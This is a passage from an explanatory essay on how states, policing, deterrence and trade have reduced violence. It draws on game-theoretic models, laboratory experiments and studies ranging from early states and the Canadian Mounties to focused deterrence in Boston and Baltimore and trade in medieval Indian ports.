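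Olson doubted that voluntary agreement could create order in a large population, because one person among a million gets only about a millionth of the benefit. He wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that got its peaceful order by voluntary agreement. Conquest can establish an enforcer and compulsory taxes can then sustain it, so the two theories are compatible. In the model's terms, a state that punishes tax evaders is punishing second-order free riders.

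### Anarchy in the laboratory

Duffy and Kim's *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (2003) studies what a government adds when people can either produce or rob. In each of thirty rounds, ten students chose between the two roles, which had neutral names. Producers divided their time between production and defence, and robbers took a share of the output. Under the rules, robbers earned more than producers whenever producers spent less than about 77 percent of their time on defence, however many robbers there were.

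Producers would all benefit from defending themselves heavily enough to make robbery unprofitable. But if there were no robbers, each producer would prefer to spend his time producing, and robbery would become profitable again. The predicted equilibrium without a government has seven robbers and three producers, with the producers spending 70 percent of their time on defence. A robber earns $0.60 a round and a producer $0.41.

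In other sessions, an eleventh student acted as the government and set the share of time that all producers had to spend on defence. The best choice was 80 percent. In theory, nobody would then rob and everyone would earn $1.20 a round, still far less than the $6 each would earn if nobody robbed or needed defence.

The results were fairly close to these predictions. Over the last ten rounds, groups without a government averaged slightly more than seven robbers, and producers spent 56 percent of their time on defence. In one group, everyone chose robbery in two of the thirty rounds, so there was nothing to steal. Groups with a government averaged 0.57 robbers over the same last ten rounds. All three students who played the government learned to choose 80 percent, but each later tried 70 percent, hoping the others would stay honest, and had little success.

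Students earned an average of $34.95 with a government and $28.60 without one. The theory implies a difference of about $20 over thirty rounds, so the government helped much less than predicted. It took time to find the right policy, and producers without a government gained by wasting less time on defence than the theory predicted.

The experiment is good evidence that people will accept a common rule and gain from it. It is weaker evidence for the Leviathan argument, because the government organised defence but punished nobody. The government also received the same payoff as a producer and could not steal, so the experiment's design excluded the problem that concerned Olson.

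The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a minimal state could grow out of private associations for protection. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) reports an experiment based on his ideas, in which participants could use their resources to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder. Letting them form groups and pool resources did not increase cooperation and may have worsened conflict. This is unsurprising, since a group that can protect its members can also help them plunder outsiders.

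### Violence before and under the first states

Pinker estimates that rates of violent death fell fivefold when the first states took control of bands, tribes and chiefdoms. If he is right, this is the largest test of the Leviathan argument. But the figure includes deaths in war and raids as well as private killings, so it cannot show how much early states reduced homicide in particular.

In a 2023 study, the economic historian Joerg Baten and two colleagues counted head injuries and weapon wounds in more than 3,500 skeletons from the Middle East, dating from about 12,000 to 400 BCE. The share of people with such injuries was highest between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when settlements were growing but states had barely begun to form. It fell over the next 1,800 years, as cities and states developed, and rose again after about 1500 BCE.

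The Leviathan argument predicts this fall in violence, but other parts of the pattern complicate it. Violence had increased before states appeared, so comparing states with the centuries just before them exaggerates the difference between states and stateless life in general. The later increase happened in a region that had known states for well over a thousand years. Bones also rarely show whether a person was injured in battle or in a quarrel with a neighbour.

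Some scholars doubt that stateless people were usually so violent. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson has argued that Pinker's prehistoric figures come from a selection of unusually violent sites. Olson, who accepted the state as a source of order, believed that hunter-gatherer bands of 50 or 100 people normally kept the peace by agreement. Each family in such a small group gets a large share of the benefits of peace and can respond to what every other family does.

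Before colonial rule, the Gebusi were a clear exception to Olson's claim, since they lived in small communities and killed one another often. Stateless societies evidently differed greatly in how violent they were, as one would expect if they were playing repeated games with several equilibria. This variation makes any single ratio between stateless and state violence hard to defend, because the ratio depends heavily on which societies a scholar counts.

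The first states did not necessarily set out to protect anyone. Sánchez de la Sierra cites archaeological evidence that their basic functions first emerged when an armed elite, often foreign, wanted to collect taxes. Many of these states failed to win legitimacy. If they did reduce violence between their subjects, they probably did so for the same reason as a stationary bandit, to have more to tax.

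### The Mounties on the Canadian prairies

A more recent frontier has better records. Pinker suggested that western Canada became less violent than the American West because the Mounted Police arrived before most settlers and spared them the need for a code of honour. The economist Pascual Restrepo tested this idea by comparing prairie communities near the forts that the Mounted Police had built by the late 1890s with communities farther away (*Canada's History of Violence*, The New York Times, 2015).

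In 2014, long after the police had reached the whole region, communities that had been at least 62 miles from a fort when they were settled had 45 percent more homicides per person and 55 percent more violent crime than those closer to one. The differences remained after Restrepo accounted for population and urbanisation. He concludes that settlers without protection developed a culture of violence and passed it on to their children.

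Restrepo then looked at professional ice hockey players, who grew up in different places but play under the same rules and referees. Among 737 players born on the prairies who were active between 1980 and 2007, those from places beyond the Mounties' reach received about 1.4 penalty minutes a game, and the others about 1. The difference held between players on the same team and in the same position, and after he allowed for age, experience, height and weight.

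The hockey evidence is clever because present-day policing where a player grew up cannot explain how he behaves on the ice in another city. But penalties are an imprecise measure of a code of honour, since players also receive them for clumsiness or for following a coach's wishes. Remote towns may also have taught a rougher style of play, or scouts may have chosen different kinds of players there.

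The evidence is weakest for the settlement period itself, which has no homicide statistics. Restrepo relied on the 1911 census, in which settlements far from the forts had more widows than widowers. He infers that many men had died and considers homicide the most likely cause. Accidents could also have killed them, since remote farms, mines and logging camps were dangerous places to work. Widows also outnumber widowers if husbands are older than their wives or if widowers remarry sooner than widows.

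Places far from a fort may also have been far from railways, schools and doctors. Poor access to hospitals could explain some of the extra deaths today, though not the higher rate of violent crime. The Mounties also did not choose the sites of their forts at random. The comparison understates their effect if they built where they expected trouble, and overstates it if they built where orderly settlers were likely to come.

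According to the abstract reproduced in Past Speaks' *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace* (2015), state force crowded out violent norms that immigrants had brought with them. This fits Grosjean's finding that Scots-Irish settlement in America is associated with higher homicide rates today only where institutions were weak. Because the two studies cover different countries, together they make an early effect of the state more likely than either does alone.

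The history of the prairies' native peoples fits less well with the story that the Mounties brought peace. Macleod and Rollason (1997), in *‘Restrain the Lawless Savages’*, studied the criminal courts of the North West Territories between 1878 and 1885. Apart from livestock theft, crime rates among native people were less than a fifth of those among whites, despite severe hardship. Canadian officials introduced criminal law cautiously, and native ways of settling disputes continued to work. The court records may miss violence that native communities dealt with themselves, but they give no sign that these communities needed the Mounties in order to live peacefully.

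Not everyone regarded the Mounted Police as neutral. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Settler work* recounts that the force investigated complaints against itself and commonly dismissed them. It also quotes the Métis scholar Howard Adams, who wrote that Mounties paraded through native settlements to intimidate the inhabitants. Restrepo's results are compatible with this account, because a police force can protect settlers from one another, and so lower their need for honour, while frightening other people under its control.

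### Coercion and legitimacy

The sociologist Norbert Elias proposed the best-known theory crediting the state with Europe's decline in homicide. He argued that as rulers gained a monopoly of force and people became more economically dependent on one another, everyday life grew more predictable and people learned to restrain themselves and think ahead. Eisner observes that this theory fits the long decline remarkably well, but that scholars devised most explanations after seeing the trend. Checking whether homicide fell first and fastest where states grew strongest would be a fairer test.

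Homicide did not always fall where the state was stronger, or require a stronger state to fall. Eisner points to the Low Countries, where homicide fell early although political power remained divided among towns and provinces. Italian cities had large police forces, yet their homicide rates stayed high for centuries. In colonial New England, killing became much rarer although the courts did not become correspondingly stronger.

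The Dutch case counts against the idea that centralisation itself made people peaceful, but it is weaker evidence against the Leviathan argument. That argument requires someone nearby who can punish an attacker. A town court can do that as well as a royal court, and a divided country may still have effective local government.

Italy is the more serious problem because it had the officers that the argument requires. Eisner suggests that coercion works poorly when people do not regard the authorities as legitimate. The reasons could be practical and have little to do with abstract respect for the law. People who distrust a court will not testify, so more attackers escape. They may also see a conviction as a victory for the other family and avenge it, or shame a man for going to court.

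Two cities with the same laws, sentences and number of constables could have very different amounts of violence if witnesses are more willing to testify in one than in the other. In the earlier example with Pinker's payoffs, one attacker in ten came to trial, and with a punishment of 150, peace still depended on people trusting one another. If witnesses come forward and four in ten attackers come to trial, the expected penalty rises from 15 to 60, and peace is the better choice even for a man who expects an attack.

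The Congolese evidence also favours Eisner's suggestion. Local militias and outside groups both had guns and collected taxes, but only the militias and the army left households better off. On the other hand, homicide in Italy fell steeply after the middle of the nineteenth century, around the time the country became a single state. Unification alone was not enough, since Palermo remained far more violent than Milan under the same national government. The state may have won much more cooperation in Milan than in Palermo.

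Explaining peace by a government's legitimacy is circular if the only evidence of legitimacy is that its subjects were peaceful. Separate evidence is needed, such as how often people brought lawsuits, testified against their own relatives or paid taxes without being forced to. If New England's courts did not become stronger, the fall in killing there is consistent with colonists trusting the courts more, but also with colonists feeling closer to one another and quarrelling less, whatever they thought of the courts.

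There are also theoretical reasons to rely less on a sovereign. An authoritarian ruler may stop his subjects from fighting one another but then become the main danger to them, or rivals may use violence to take his place. When the Pacifist's Dilemma is repeated, reciprocity can restrain people without a ruler. Constitutional democracy applies some of this logic to politics, because rivals with equal rights take turns in office and each has reason to spare opponents who may govern next.

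But reciprocity can fail to keep the peace, especially when the first attack kills. Democracies therefore still have police, so their peace does not come purely from cooperation without an enforcer. Democracy changes the enforcer's incentives. In the village where guards cost 25 a year and peace added 60 to total income, a ruler who took a third refused to pay because his share of the gain was only 20. Suppose a majority collects the same taxes and also earns a third of the village's income itself. It then receives two thirds of the gain, or 40, so it hires the guards.

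Olson thought that this kind of government arises when no leader is strong enough to become a dictator. After England's seventeenth-century civil wars, no faction could defeat all the others. In 1689 the factions' leaders settled for a parliament that included them all, an independent judiciary and a bill of rights. England's homicide rate had already fallen to about 6 per 100,000 people a year by the first half of the century, so the settlement could only have contributed to the later part of the decline.

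## Certain and concentrated punishment

A government that wants to protect its subjects still has to decide how to use a limited number of police officers and prison cells. It can try to catch more attackers, or it can punish the few it catches more severely. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other. If a crime brings a gain *g*, and with probability *p* a punishment that amounts to a loss of *f*, a man does better to refrain when

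*p* × *f* > *g*.

Suppose robbing Ben is worth 10 to Adam. Either a 60 percent chance of losing 20 or a 6 percent chance of losing 200 deters him, since the expected loss is 12 in both cases. The rarer, harsher punishment costs the state less because it requires fewer detectives and trials. Dominic Spengler of the University of York summarises Becker's result as a maximum penalty with minimum effort at detection. Becker later qualified it, adding that people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence, and that the state should also consider how likely it is to punish the innocent.

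### Certainty and severity

The evidence goes against punishment that is harsh but unlikely. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The British College of Policing cites a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the risk of being caught deterred people whatever the punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last.

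Nagin bases his view of imprisonment on five studies that he finds convincing.

| Threat | Finding |
|---|---|
| Short jail terms for people who don't pay court fines | Many more paid |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | Arrests about 20 percent lower among people with two such convictions than among similar people with one |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
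| Adult courts instead of juvenile courts at 18 in Florida | A drop in offending so small that it could be chance |
| The same change in a national survey of young men | They thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points likelier, but reported no clear change in their own crimes |

The threat over fines was mild but almost certain to be carried out. The Richmond result is less certain than it appears in the table, because O'Flaherty and Sethi cite a later study that did find a significant fall in gun killings there.

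Becker's rule is consistent with these findings if doubling a prison sentence makes it less than twice as bad to a potential offender. Durlauf and Nagin compare policies with the same expected sentence, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by the length of the sentence. A 50 percent chance of two years in prison and a 5 percent chance of twenty both give an expected sentence of one year. But suppose Adam gives each year nine tenths of the weight of the year before. Two years then count as 1.9 and twenty as only 8.8, so the likelier punishment deters him about twice as much (0.95 against 0.44). A man who is arrested can also lose his job and his friends' respect, however short the sentence. Raising the chance of arrest increases these expected losses, but lengthening the sentence does not.

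Severity still matters, since certain punishment deters nobody if it is painless. Most of the studies concern sentences that were already long, and Nagin's explanation is that each further year deters less than the one before. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) criticizes most research for overlooking how certainty, severity and speed interact. In Becker's rule, for example, a longer sentence adds little deterrence where the police seldom catch anyone. According to the Niskanen Center's *Efficient crime control*, about 70 percent of robberies and half of serious assaults in the United States lead to no punishment.

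### The inspection game

Becker's rule treats the chance of punishment as fixed, but police officers may change their behavior when criminals change theirs. The political scientist George Tsebelis (2014) called ignoring this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, a paper that dates from 1989. A man deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the probability of rain, because his decision doesn't affect the weather, whereas a driver deciding whether to speed has to consider how the police might respond.

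Suppose Adam gains 10 by robbing Ben but loses 40 if the police are on patrol that night and catch him. The police lose 2 by patrolling, and they lose 10 in public standing if a robbery goes unpunished. Each cell lists Adam's payoff first and the police's second.

| | Police patrol | Police stay in |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam robs** | −30, −2 | 10, −10 |
| **Adam stays at home** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the police always patrolled, Adam would stay at home, and the patrols would be wasted. If they never patrolled, he would rob every night, and they would want to patrol. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

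Let *q* be the probability that Adam robs. The police lose 2 by patrolling and an average of 10*q* by staying in, so they are indifferent when *q* is 1/5. Let *r* be the probability that they patrol. Adam expects 10 − 40*r* from robbing and 0 from staying at home, so he is indifferent when *r* is 1/4.

If the penalty doubles to 80, the patrol rate that leaves Adam indifferent falls to 1/8. The police then patrol half as often, but Adam still robs one night in five, because his rate depends only on the police's payoffs. Lowering the cost of a patrol to 1 would reduce crime, because the police would then be indifferent when Adam robbed one night in ten. Tsebelis's *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reports the same result in two more elaborate models.

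The result holds only if the police cannot commit themselves to a patrol rate. Suppose the chief draws up a rota that sends officers out on 30 percent of nights, chosen at random, and Adam knows they will follow it. Robbing now brings him 10 − 12 = −2 on average, so he stops, and the police lose only 0.6 a night instead of 2. The severity of the penalty also matters again. With patrols on 20 percent of nights, Adam would rob under a penalty of 40 but not under one of 80. The rota is hard to keep to, though, because once the robberies stop, every patrol looks like a waste of money.

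Commitment does not help if the police have the wrong incentives. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* analyses a game in which the police move first, and reaches the conclusion in its title. In the example, a bonus of 40 for each arrest would lead the police to patrol slightly less than a quarter of the time, so that Adam would keep robbing and they would keep catching him. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game using mainly British research and finds that harsher punishment may reduce offending, but less surely than rewarding people who obey the law.

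Tsebelis's result probably applies best to officers who decide each night how hard to work. A department that fixes its budget and shifts months ahead has partly committed to a level of enforcement, so Becker's rule better predicts how offenders will respond.

### Safety in numbers

The inspection game has one potential offender. When there are many potential offenders, each can affect the others' chance of punishment, even if police effort stays the same.

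Suppose ten men each consider committing a weekly robbery worth 10. Punishment is a loss of 20, so a 50 percent risk of it is enough to deter a man. The police and courts can punish three robbers a week. If all ten men rob, each faces a 30 percent risk and an expected loss of 6, so they all keep robbing. But if one man expects at most five of the others to rob, he would face a risk of at least 50 percent, so he doesn't rob. If every man expects the others not to rob, nobody does, because a lone robber would certainly be punished.

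The same police force and penalties can thus produce an equilibrium in which ten men rob and three are punished every week, or one in which nobody robs. Crime here shows strategic complementarity, as arming does in the preemption model, but in this case it arises because each additional robber makes robbery safer for the rest. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, find the same "safety in numbers" in a model of protest, where punishment stops deterring people once the crowd is large enough. O'Flaherty and Sethi note that the economist Alejandro Gaviria partly attributed the steep rise in murder in Colombia from the early 1970s to the early 1990s to such congestion in law enforcement.

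A temporary increase in capacity could move the ten men to the peaceful equilibrium. If the police could punish five robbers a week, even ten robbers would each face a 50 percent risk, and all would stop. The extra officers could then leave, since the capacity to punish three men a week is more than enough when nobody is robbing. The policy analyst Mark Kleiman, who proved this result with Beau Kilmer, describes it in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). He adds that greater capacity to punish can reduce actual punishment, here from three men a week to none.

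Greater severity could do the same, because a 30 percent chance of losing 34 outweighs a gain of 10. Kleiman's report *When Brute Force Fails* therefore predicts that very mild and very severe penalties will both produce less total punishment than moderate ones. But if long sentences deter as weakly as Nagin believes, a sentence might have to be extremely long to deter offenders.

### Concentrating the threat

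Kleiman and Kilmer also found a way to reach the peaceful equilibrium without extra capacity, which they call dynamic concentration. The police focus on a few offenders until those offenders stop, then use the freed capacity to deal with others.

In the example, the police first tell Adam that if he robs anyone, they will punish him before anyone else. They can punish three men, so he believes them and stops. The police can still punish three of the other nine, whose risk rises to 33 percent. They then give a second man the same warning, and so on.

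| Men who have received a warning and stopped | Men still robbing | Risk to each robber |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30% |
| 1 | 9 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 38% |
| 3 | 7 | 43% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% |

After the fourth warning, the remaining six face a 50 percent risk and stop without being warned. If the police had threatened all ten at the start, the men could have ignored the threat, because seven of them would have escaped each week.

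The plan works only if the police carry out the threat when Adam tests it, even if a worse robber goes free that week. The men must also respond to risk. If six of the ten would rob whatever happened, anyone who joined them would face only a 43 percent risk, so the police would have to keep giving priority to each man they wanted to restrain.

### Boston's Operation Ceasefire

Focused deterrence is the closest thing to a practical test of this idea. It began in Boston in the mid-1990s, when researchers and officials found that a very small number of gang members, already well known to the authorities, were responsible for most killings of young people. In Operation Ceasefire, police officers, prosecutors and probation officials met the gangs and told them that they would respond to a shooting with enforcement against the whole group. Until the shooting stopped, they said, "nobody is going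 to so much as jaywalk". Youth workers and clergy offered help to members who wanted to leave gang life and urged the others to stop shooting.

The police had many ways to carry out the threat. Gang members often had unpaid fines, outstanding warrants or probation conditions, and many sold drugs. The police could not pursue all of this against every gang all the time, but they could against a gang that had just killed someone. If every gang believes that the next to kill will get the full attention of the police, each has a reason not to kill. The threat is weakest during a crackdown, when other gangs may think the police are too busy to deal with them.

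The threat might also reduce fear. In *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019) suggest that a citywide warning can weaken the norm of "kill or be killed", because each gang knows that its enemies are under the same rule. O'Flaherty and Sethi likewise consider the public message crucial.

The original evaluation found that youth homicides in Boston fell by 63 percent. But O'Flaherty and Sethi point out that nobody tested the programme with a controlled experiment, and homicides were falling in many American cities at the time. They cite a comparison of 95 large cities by Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which Boston's fall in gun homicides of people aged 15 to 24 did not differ significantly from the average. Boston had only 21 youth gun homicides in 1996 and 10 in 1999, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect.

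O'Flaherty and Sethi think some of the sceptical tests may have been too strict. If young men shoot less, older men may have less reason to shoot first, and a study that uses adult killings as its comparison will then underestimate the programme's effect. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the programme could have worked better than the tests suggest.

### Fifty evaluations

Braga and colleagues' 2019 review pooled 24 evaluations of focused deterrence, none of them a randomised trial. Nineteen reported a significant reduction in some type of crime. The average effect was 0.38 standard deviations, but it depended heavily on how the evaluators chose their comparison groups.

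| Evaluations | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.38 |
| Closely matched comparison group | 0.19 |
| Poorly matched comparison group, or none | 0.70 |
| Journal articles | 0.48 |
| Reports and other work outside journals | 0.16 |
| All 24, adjusted for studies that may be missing | 0.22 |

Weak designs can exaggerate the effect because cities tend to start such programmes after an unusually violent period, when killing would probably have fallen anyway. Programmes aimed at gangs had the largest average effect, 0.66, compared with 0.20 for individuals and 0.09 for drug markets. But nine of the twelve gang evaluations had weak designs, which may explain part of the difference. When Boston revived Ceasefire in the mid-2000s, a better study compared gangs that received warnings with similar gangs that had not. It found 31 percent fewer shootings among the warned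 gangs, half the original estimate.

*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) extended the review to 50 evaluations and found that crime fell by an average of 23 percent. The average fall was 16 percent in the nine that were randomised trials.

The trials are the best evidence that such programmes reduce offending, but most tested warnings to individuals, not the threat against groups. Trials of individuals may also fail to count the retaliatory shootings avoided when one shooting is prevented. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single randomised trial with groups, in the English West Midlands, where members of organised crime groups in the programme were 35 percent less likely to be arrested. In a New York trial, parolees who had to attend warning meetings had fewer parole violations, but there was no significant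 difference in arrests.

Kleiman and Kilmer's theory also predicts that a city that reaches the peaceful equilibrium will stay there as long as the threat of punishment remains believable. In Kansas City, homicide was 40 percent lower after one month of the programme, 34 percent lower after three and 29 percent lower after six, but the programme had no significant effect after twelve months. Boston revived its programme because gang violence had grown again. Either the threat lapsed in these cities or the programmes had only suppressed violence for a time.

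### Baltimore

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Baltimore's Western District, which had one of the highest homicide rates of any US police district. From January 2022, officials met weekly to identify people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Detectives, outreach workers and residents then warned these people and offered them services, while the police tried to arrest those they suspected of gun violence.

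Kapustin and colleagues compared the district with similar parts of Baltimore that the programme had not yet reached. Over 18 months, the number of people shot or killed fell by about a third and carjackings by about 40 percent, with no sign that the violence had moved elsewhere. The Crime and Justice Policy Lab's *Analyzing the Impact of Baltimore's Group Violence Reduction Strategy* (2024) had earlier estimated a fall of about a quarter in shootings and homicides.

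Total arrests did not change, but arrests for serious violent crimes rose by 81 percent, which fits the idea of concentrating the same resources on fewer people. The share of violent crimes that the police solved rose only from about 8 to 10 percent, too little by itself to change Becker's calculation much for an average offender. But people who had been warned said in interviews that they now thought they were much more likely to be caught. Apart from deterrence, violence may also have fallen because the police locked up some violent men and because others accepted help. Kapustin and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains most of the decline.

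Baltimore's homicide rate fell by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2025, while homicides were also falling nationally. Kapustin and colleagues estimate that the city's rate over this period was about 25 percent lower than trends in other large cities would predict. The programme's effect in the Western District accounts for only about a fifth of that gap. The programme's expansion may explain more of it, but so may other changes in the city.

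Several of the researchers helped Baltimore run the programme, some of them for pay, though Kapustin and Chalfin had no such ties. Among those who helped was Anthony Braga, the lead author of both reviews, who had also evaluated both Boston programmes. These ties make independent trials more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence* describes an independent trial with 2,976 participants across five English cities. Delivery ended in March 2026, and the results are due in late 2027. Staff found it hard to convey a threat of punishment to young people when court cases took so long.

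### Punishing a group for one member's act

An obvious objection to the Boston threat is that it punishes people for a killing they neither committed nor ordered. Its defenders can reply that the police penalise members only for their own offences, such as dealing drugs or breaking probation. This only partly answers the objection, because if the police would have overlooked those offences had someone else not committed a shooting, the shooting is the real reason for the punishment. Police lists may also include a man who merely grew up with gang members, and he cannot avoid the penalty by behaving well.

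The practical argument for group punishment is that members can restrain one another, as when a clan polices its own offenders. Suppose each of a gang's twenty members would lose 5 if one of them killed someone. If the risk of hiding an angry friend's gun is equivalent to a loss of 2, a member gains by hiding it when he thinks the chance that the friend would otherwise use it is above 40 percent. Braga and colleagues cite fieldwork in Chicago, where gangs that feared the police response kept guns from their younger and more impulsive members. But each member may leave the task to the others, and a low-ranking member may have no influence over the man with the gun.

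If the other nineteen members of a gang cannot restrain the one who kills, punishing the group harms them without preventing the killing. It may also convince them that the police are unjust and make them less willing to testify. Baltimore's practice of arresting only people suspected of violence avoids much of this problem, but it puts less pressure on the rest of the gang than Boston's approach did.

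## Trade, mobility and changed values

A police warning may lead a gang member to put his gun away without making him want to use it any less. Many scholars think violence also declined because people came to need one another more or to want violence less.

### When trade protects a trader

In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu called commerce a cure for destructive prejudices. Yet mobs have repeatedly attacked minorities who lived by trade, such as Jews in Europe, Chinese people in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, explains why trade does not always prevent such violence, using a model in which local people and newcomers meet repeatedly. Anyone can produce goods, attack someone or leave town, but newcomers can leave more easily because they have contacts elsewhere.

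Suppose Ben is a newcomer, and Adam is strong enough to rob him of goods worth 30 and drive him out. Adam values income in any year at nine tenths of the same income a year earlier, so a permanent income of 1 a year, starting next year, is worth 9 to him now. Whether Adam gains by robbing Ben depends on what Ben does for a living.

| Ben's position | Adam's yearly income after Ben leaves | Value of the attack to Adam |
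|---|---|---|
| He supplies goods Adam cannot get elsewhere | falls by 5 | 30 − 45 = −15 |
| Adam's cousin can take over most of the trade | falls by 1 | 30 − 9 = 21 |
| He owns a mill, which Adam can seize and run | unchanged | 30 |
| He sells the same goods as Adam | rises by 2 | 30 + 18 = 48 |
| He supplies goods Adam cannot get elsewhere, and has grown rich (goods worth 100) | falls by 5 | 100 − 45 = 55 |

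Trade therefore protects Ben only if he supplies something that Adam wants and cannot easily seize or replace. Even then, Ben is in danger if he keeps most of the profit. Jha concludes that lasting peace also requires a way to share the gains, such as competition between traders, which lowers their prices. A newcomer who competes with local people is at greater risk than a local competitor, because he is easier to drive away.

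If twenty traders compete to supply the town, Adam loses little by robbing one, unless the others leave or refuse to deal with him. In the ports of Gujarat and Malabar in western India, merchant guilds and other associations helped organise such boycotts when powerful men threatened members of one religion.

### Medieval ports and later riots

Jha tested the theory on Hindus and Muslims in South Asia. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean. The pilgrimage to Mecca had created an enormous textile market that was open only to Muslims. Hindus could not seize the Muslims' trading contacts or copy their sea routes in short stages, as they could have done with a land route. Any Muslim could enter the trade, so competition limited profits. In 1026 an Afghan army sacked the Hindu pilgrimage town of Somnath, but in 1262 the authorities of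 its rebuilt temple granted land to a Muslim trader.

Jha identified 59 towns that had been medieval trading ports and counted their Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade. The ports averaged 0.14 riots each, compared with 1.12 in other towns. One port in ten had at least one riot, compared with about four in ten other towns. Using 248 towns with complete records, Jha estimated that ports had about a fifth as many riots as towns with similar geography. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, so one would usually expect more violence there.

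Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy the Muslim networks, were more likely than other towns to have riots. The overseas ports of 1907 had no fewer riots than other towns, so being a port was not enough to reduce rioting.

Surat and Ahmedabad, less than 140 miles apart, illustrate the difference. Surat was a pilgrimage port, while in Ahmedabad Hindu and Muslim weavers competed to sell to a Muslim court. The two cities have similar shares of Muslims. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, more than 324 people died in Ahmedabad over 24 days of rioting, while Surat had a reputation as an "oasis of peace".

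Muslim traders may have chosen towns that were already tolerant. To check this, Jha used natural harbours, inlets that sheltered ships from the monsoon, which presumably had nothing to do with the inhabitants' attitudes. About four fifths of the medieval ports had one. The estimates based on harbours all point to fewer riots in ports, but most are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Only 17 percent of towns that had a natural harbour but never became medieval ports had a riot, which is closer to the figure for ports than for other towns. Part of the unadjusted difference between ports and other towns may therefore come from being on the coast, although Jha's main estimates allow for this.

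Peace between Hindus and Muslims is also weak evidence of how often men killed neighbours of their own religion, because a riot is a different kind of event from a stabbing in a tavern. Most of the ports had also had at least one riot by 1995, although between 1950 and 1995 they had somewhat less than half as many as similar towns.

People who trade have more to lose from fighting but also more to quarrel about, and comparisons of small-scale societies show mixed results. Grueter cites an analysis in which communities that traded food fought each other less, but also research in which conflicts turned into war more often between trading partners.

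### Trade in the laboratory

In 2011, Pinker noted that nobody had tested the pacifying effect of trade in the laboratory. Researchers have since tested whether trade restrains attacks and, separately, whether it creates goodwill.

The best evidence that trade encourages restraint is the "rocket" experiment by Abbink and colleagues, in which unequally armed players struck each other much less often when they had the chance to trade. In each round, the trading pairs bargained over 7 Australian dollars. If they failed to agree, each player kept only a lottery prize of between $1.70 and $3.40. Nearly nine times out of ten, both players ended up asking for an equal share.

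Yet the traders spent an average of $3.27 each on rockets, compared with $2.43 among players who could not trade. Early strikes lowered the second figure by ending some arms races, but even in pairs that stayed peaceful, traders spent $3.63 and the others $3.17. Trade seems to have made attacking more costly without making players feel safe.

Dufwenberg, Johansson-Stenman and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Markets or Kind Commerce?*, tested for goodwill among 522 students in Innsbruck. They put the students in groups of four and gave them locks and keys that were worth money only in matching pairs. In some groups everyone already had matching pairs, in others each student swapped a key with one partner, and in the rest they bought and sold keys in a small market. Almost all the students agreed to trade, and those in groups where everyone agreed earned as much as students who had no need to trade.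 Each student then received 90 tokens and could give some to the other three in the group.

Market traders gave each of the others an average of 14.8 tokens. Students who had swapped keys gave 12.2, the same as those who had not traded. When students who had swapped keys could give different amounts to different people, they gave more to their partner than to the others. Trading therefore seems to have made students more generous towards the people they traded with. The experiment does not show that markets make people kinder to outsiders, because anyone in a market group might have been a trading partner. The market effect was also modest, and it failed the stricter of the two statistical tests that Dufwenberg and colleagues used.

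*Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when people can earn money without needing each other. In each of sixty rounds, an attacker and a defender received 20 units each. The attacker took whatever the defender had left if he spent more on attack than the defender spent on defence. In a second version, each player could also earn 30 units by investing enough in production. When players spent anything on conflict, they spent 38 percent of their units in this version, compared with 54 percent in the first. But they did not clearly do so less often, and attackers won almost as many rounds (27 percent compared with 30). This is consistent with Jha's model, since an attacker with his own income who buys nothing from his victim loses no supplier by attacking him.

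Trade may also give people a threat short of violence, because they can stop trading. *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang, 2026) describes an experiment designed partly to test whether people choose closer economic ties for this reason.

### Do people who move judge others more fairly?

Trade and moving house both bring people into contact with strangers. In a simulation by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, agents belonged to visible groups and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Agents that helped only their own group became dominant. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) added movement and memory to this model.

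The agents live on a grid, each with up to four neighbours. Helping a neighbour lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to have offspring, which appear on an adjacent empty square and inherit their parent's traits, apart from occasional mutations. One agent in ten dies at each step. Some agents treat a neighbour according to its group and their last encounter with any member of that group, while others consider only their last encounter with that neighbour. Each agent may also move to a random empty square.

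| Chance of moving at each step | Result after 30,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 75% judge by group; most of these help their own group and refuse to help others |
| Above 2% | About 80% judge individuals, and about 70% of these play tit for tat |
| Above 10% | Cooperation breaks down and most agents defect |

Without movement, offspring stay near their parents and each group forms clusters. An agent then meets mainly its own group and loses little by refusing to help outsiders. Movement breaks up the clusters, so agents deal with other groups more often. Members of each group also come to behave less alike, which makes group membership a poor guide to what an individual will do.

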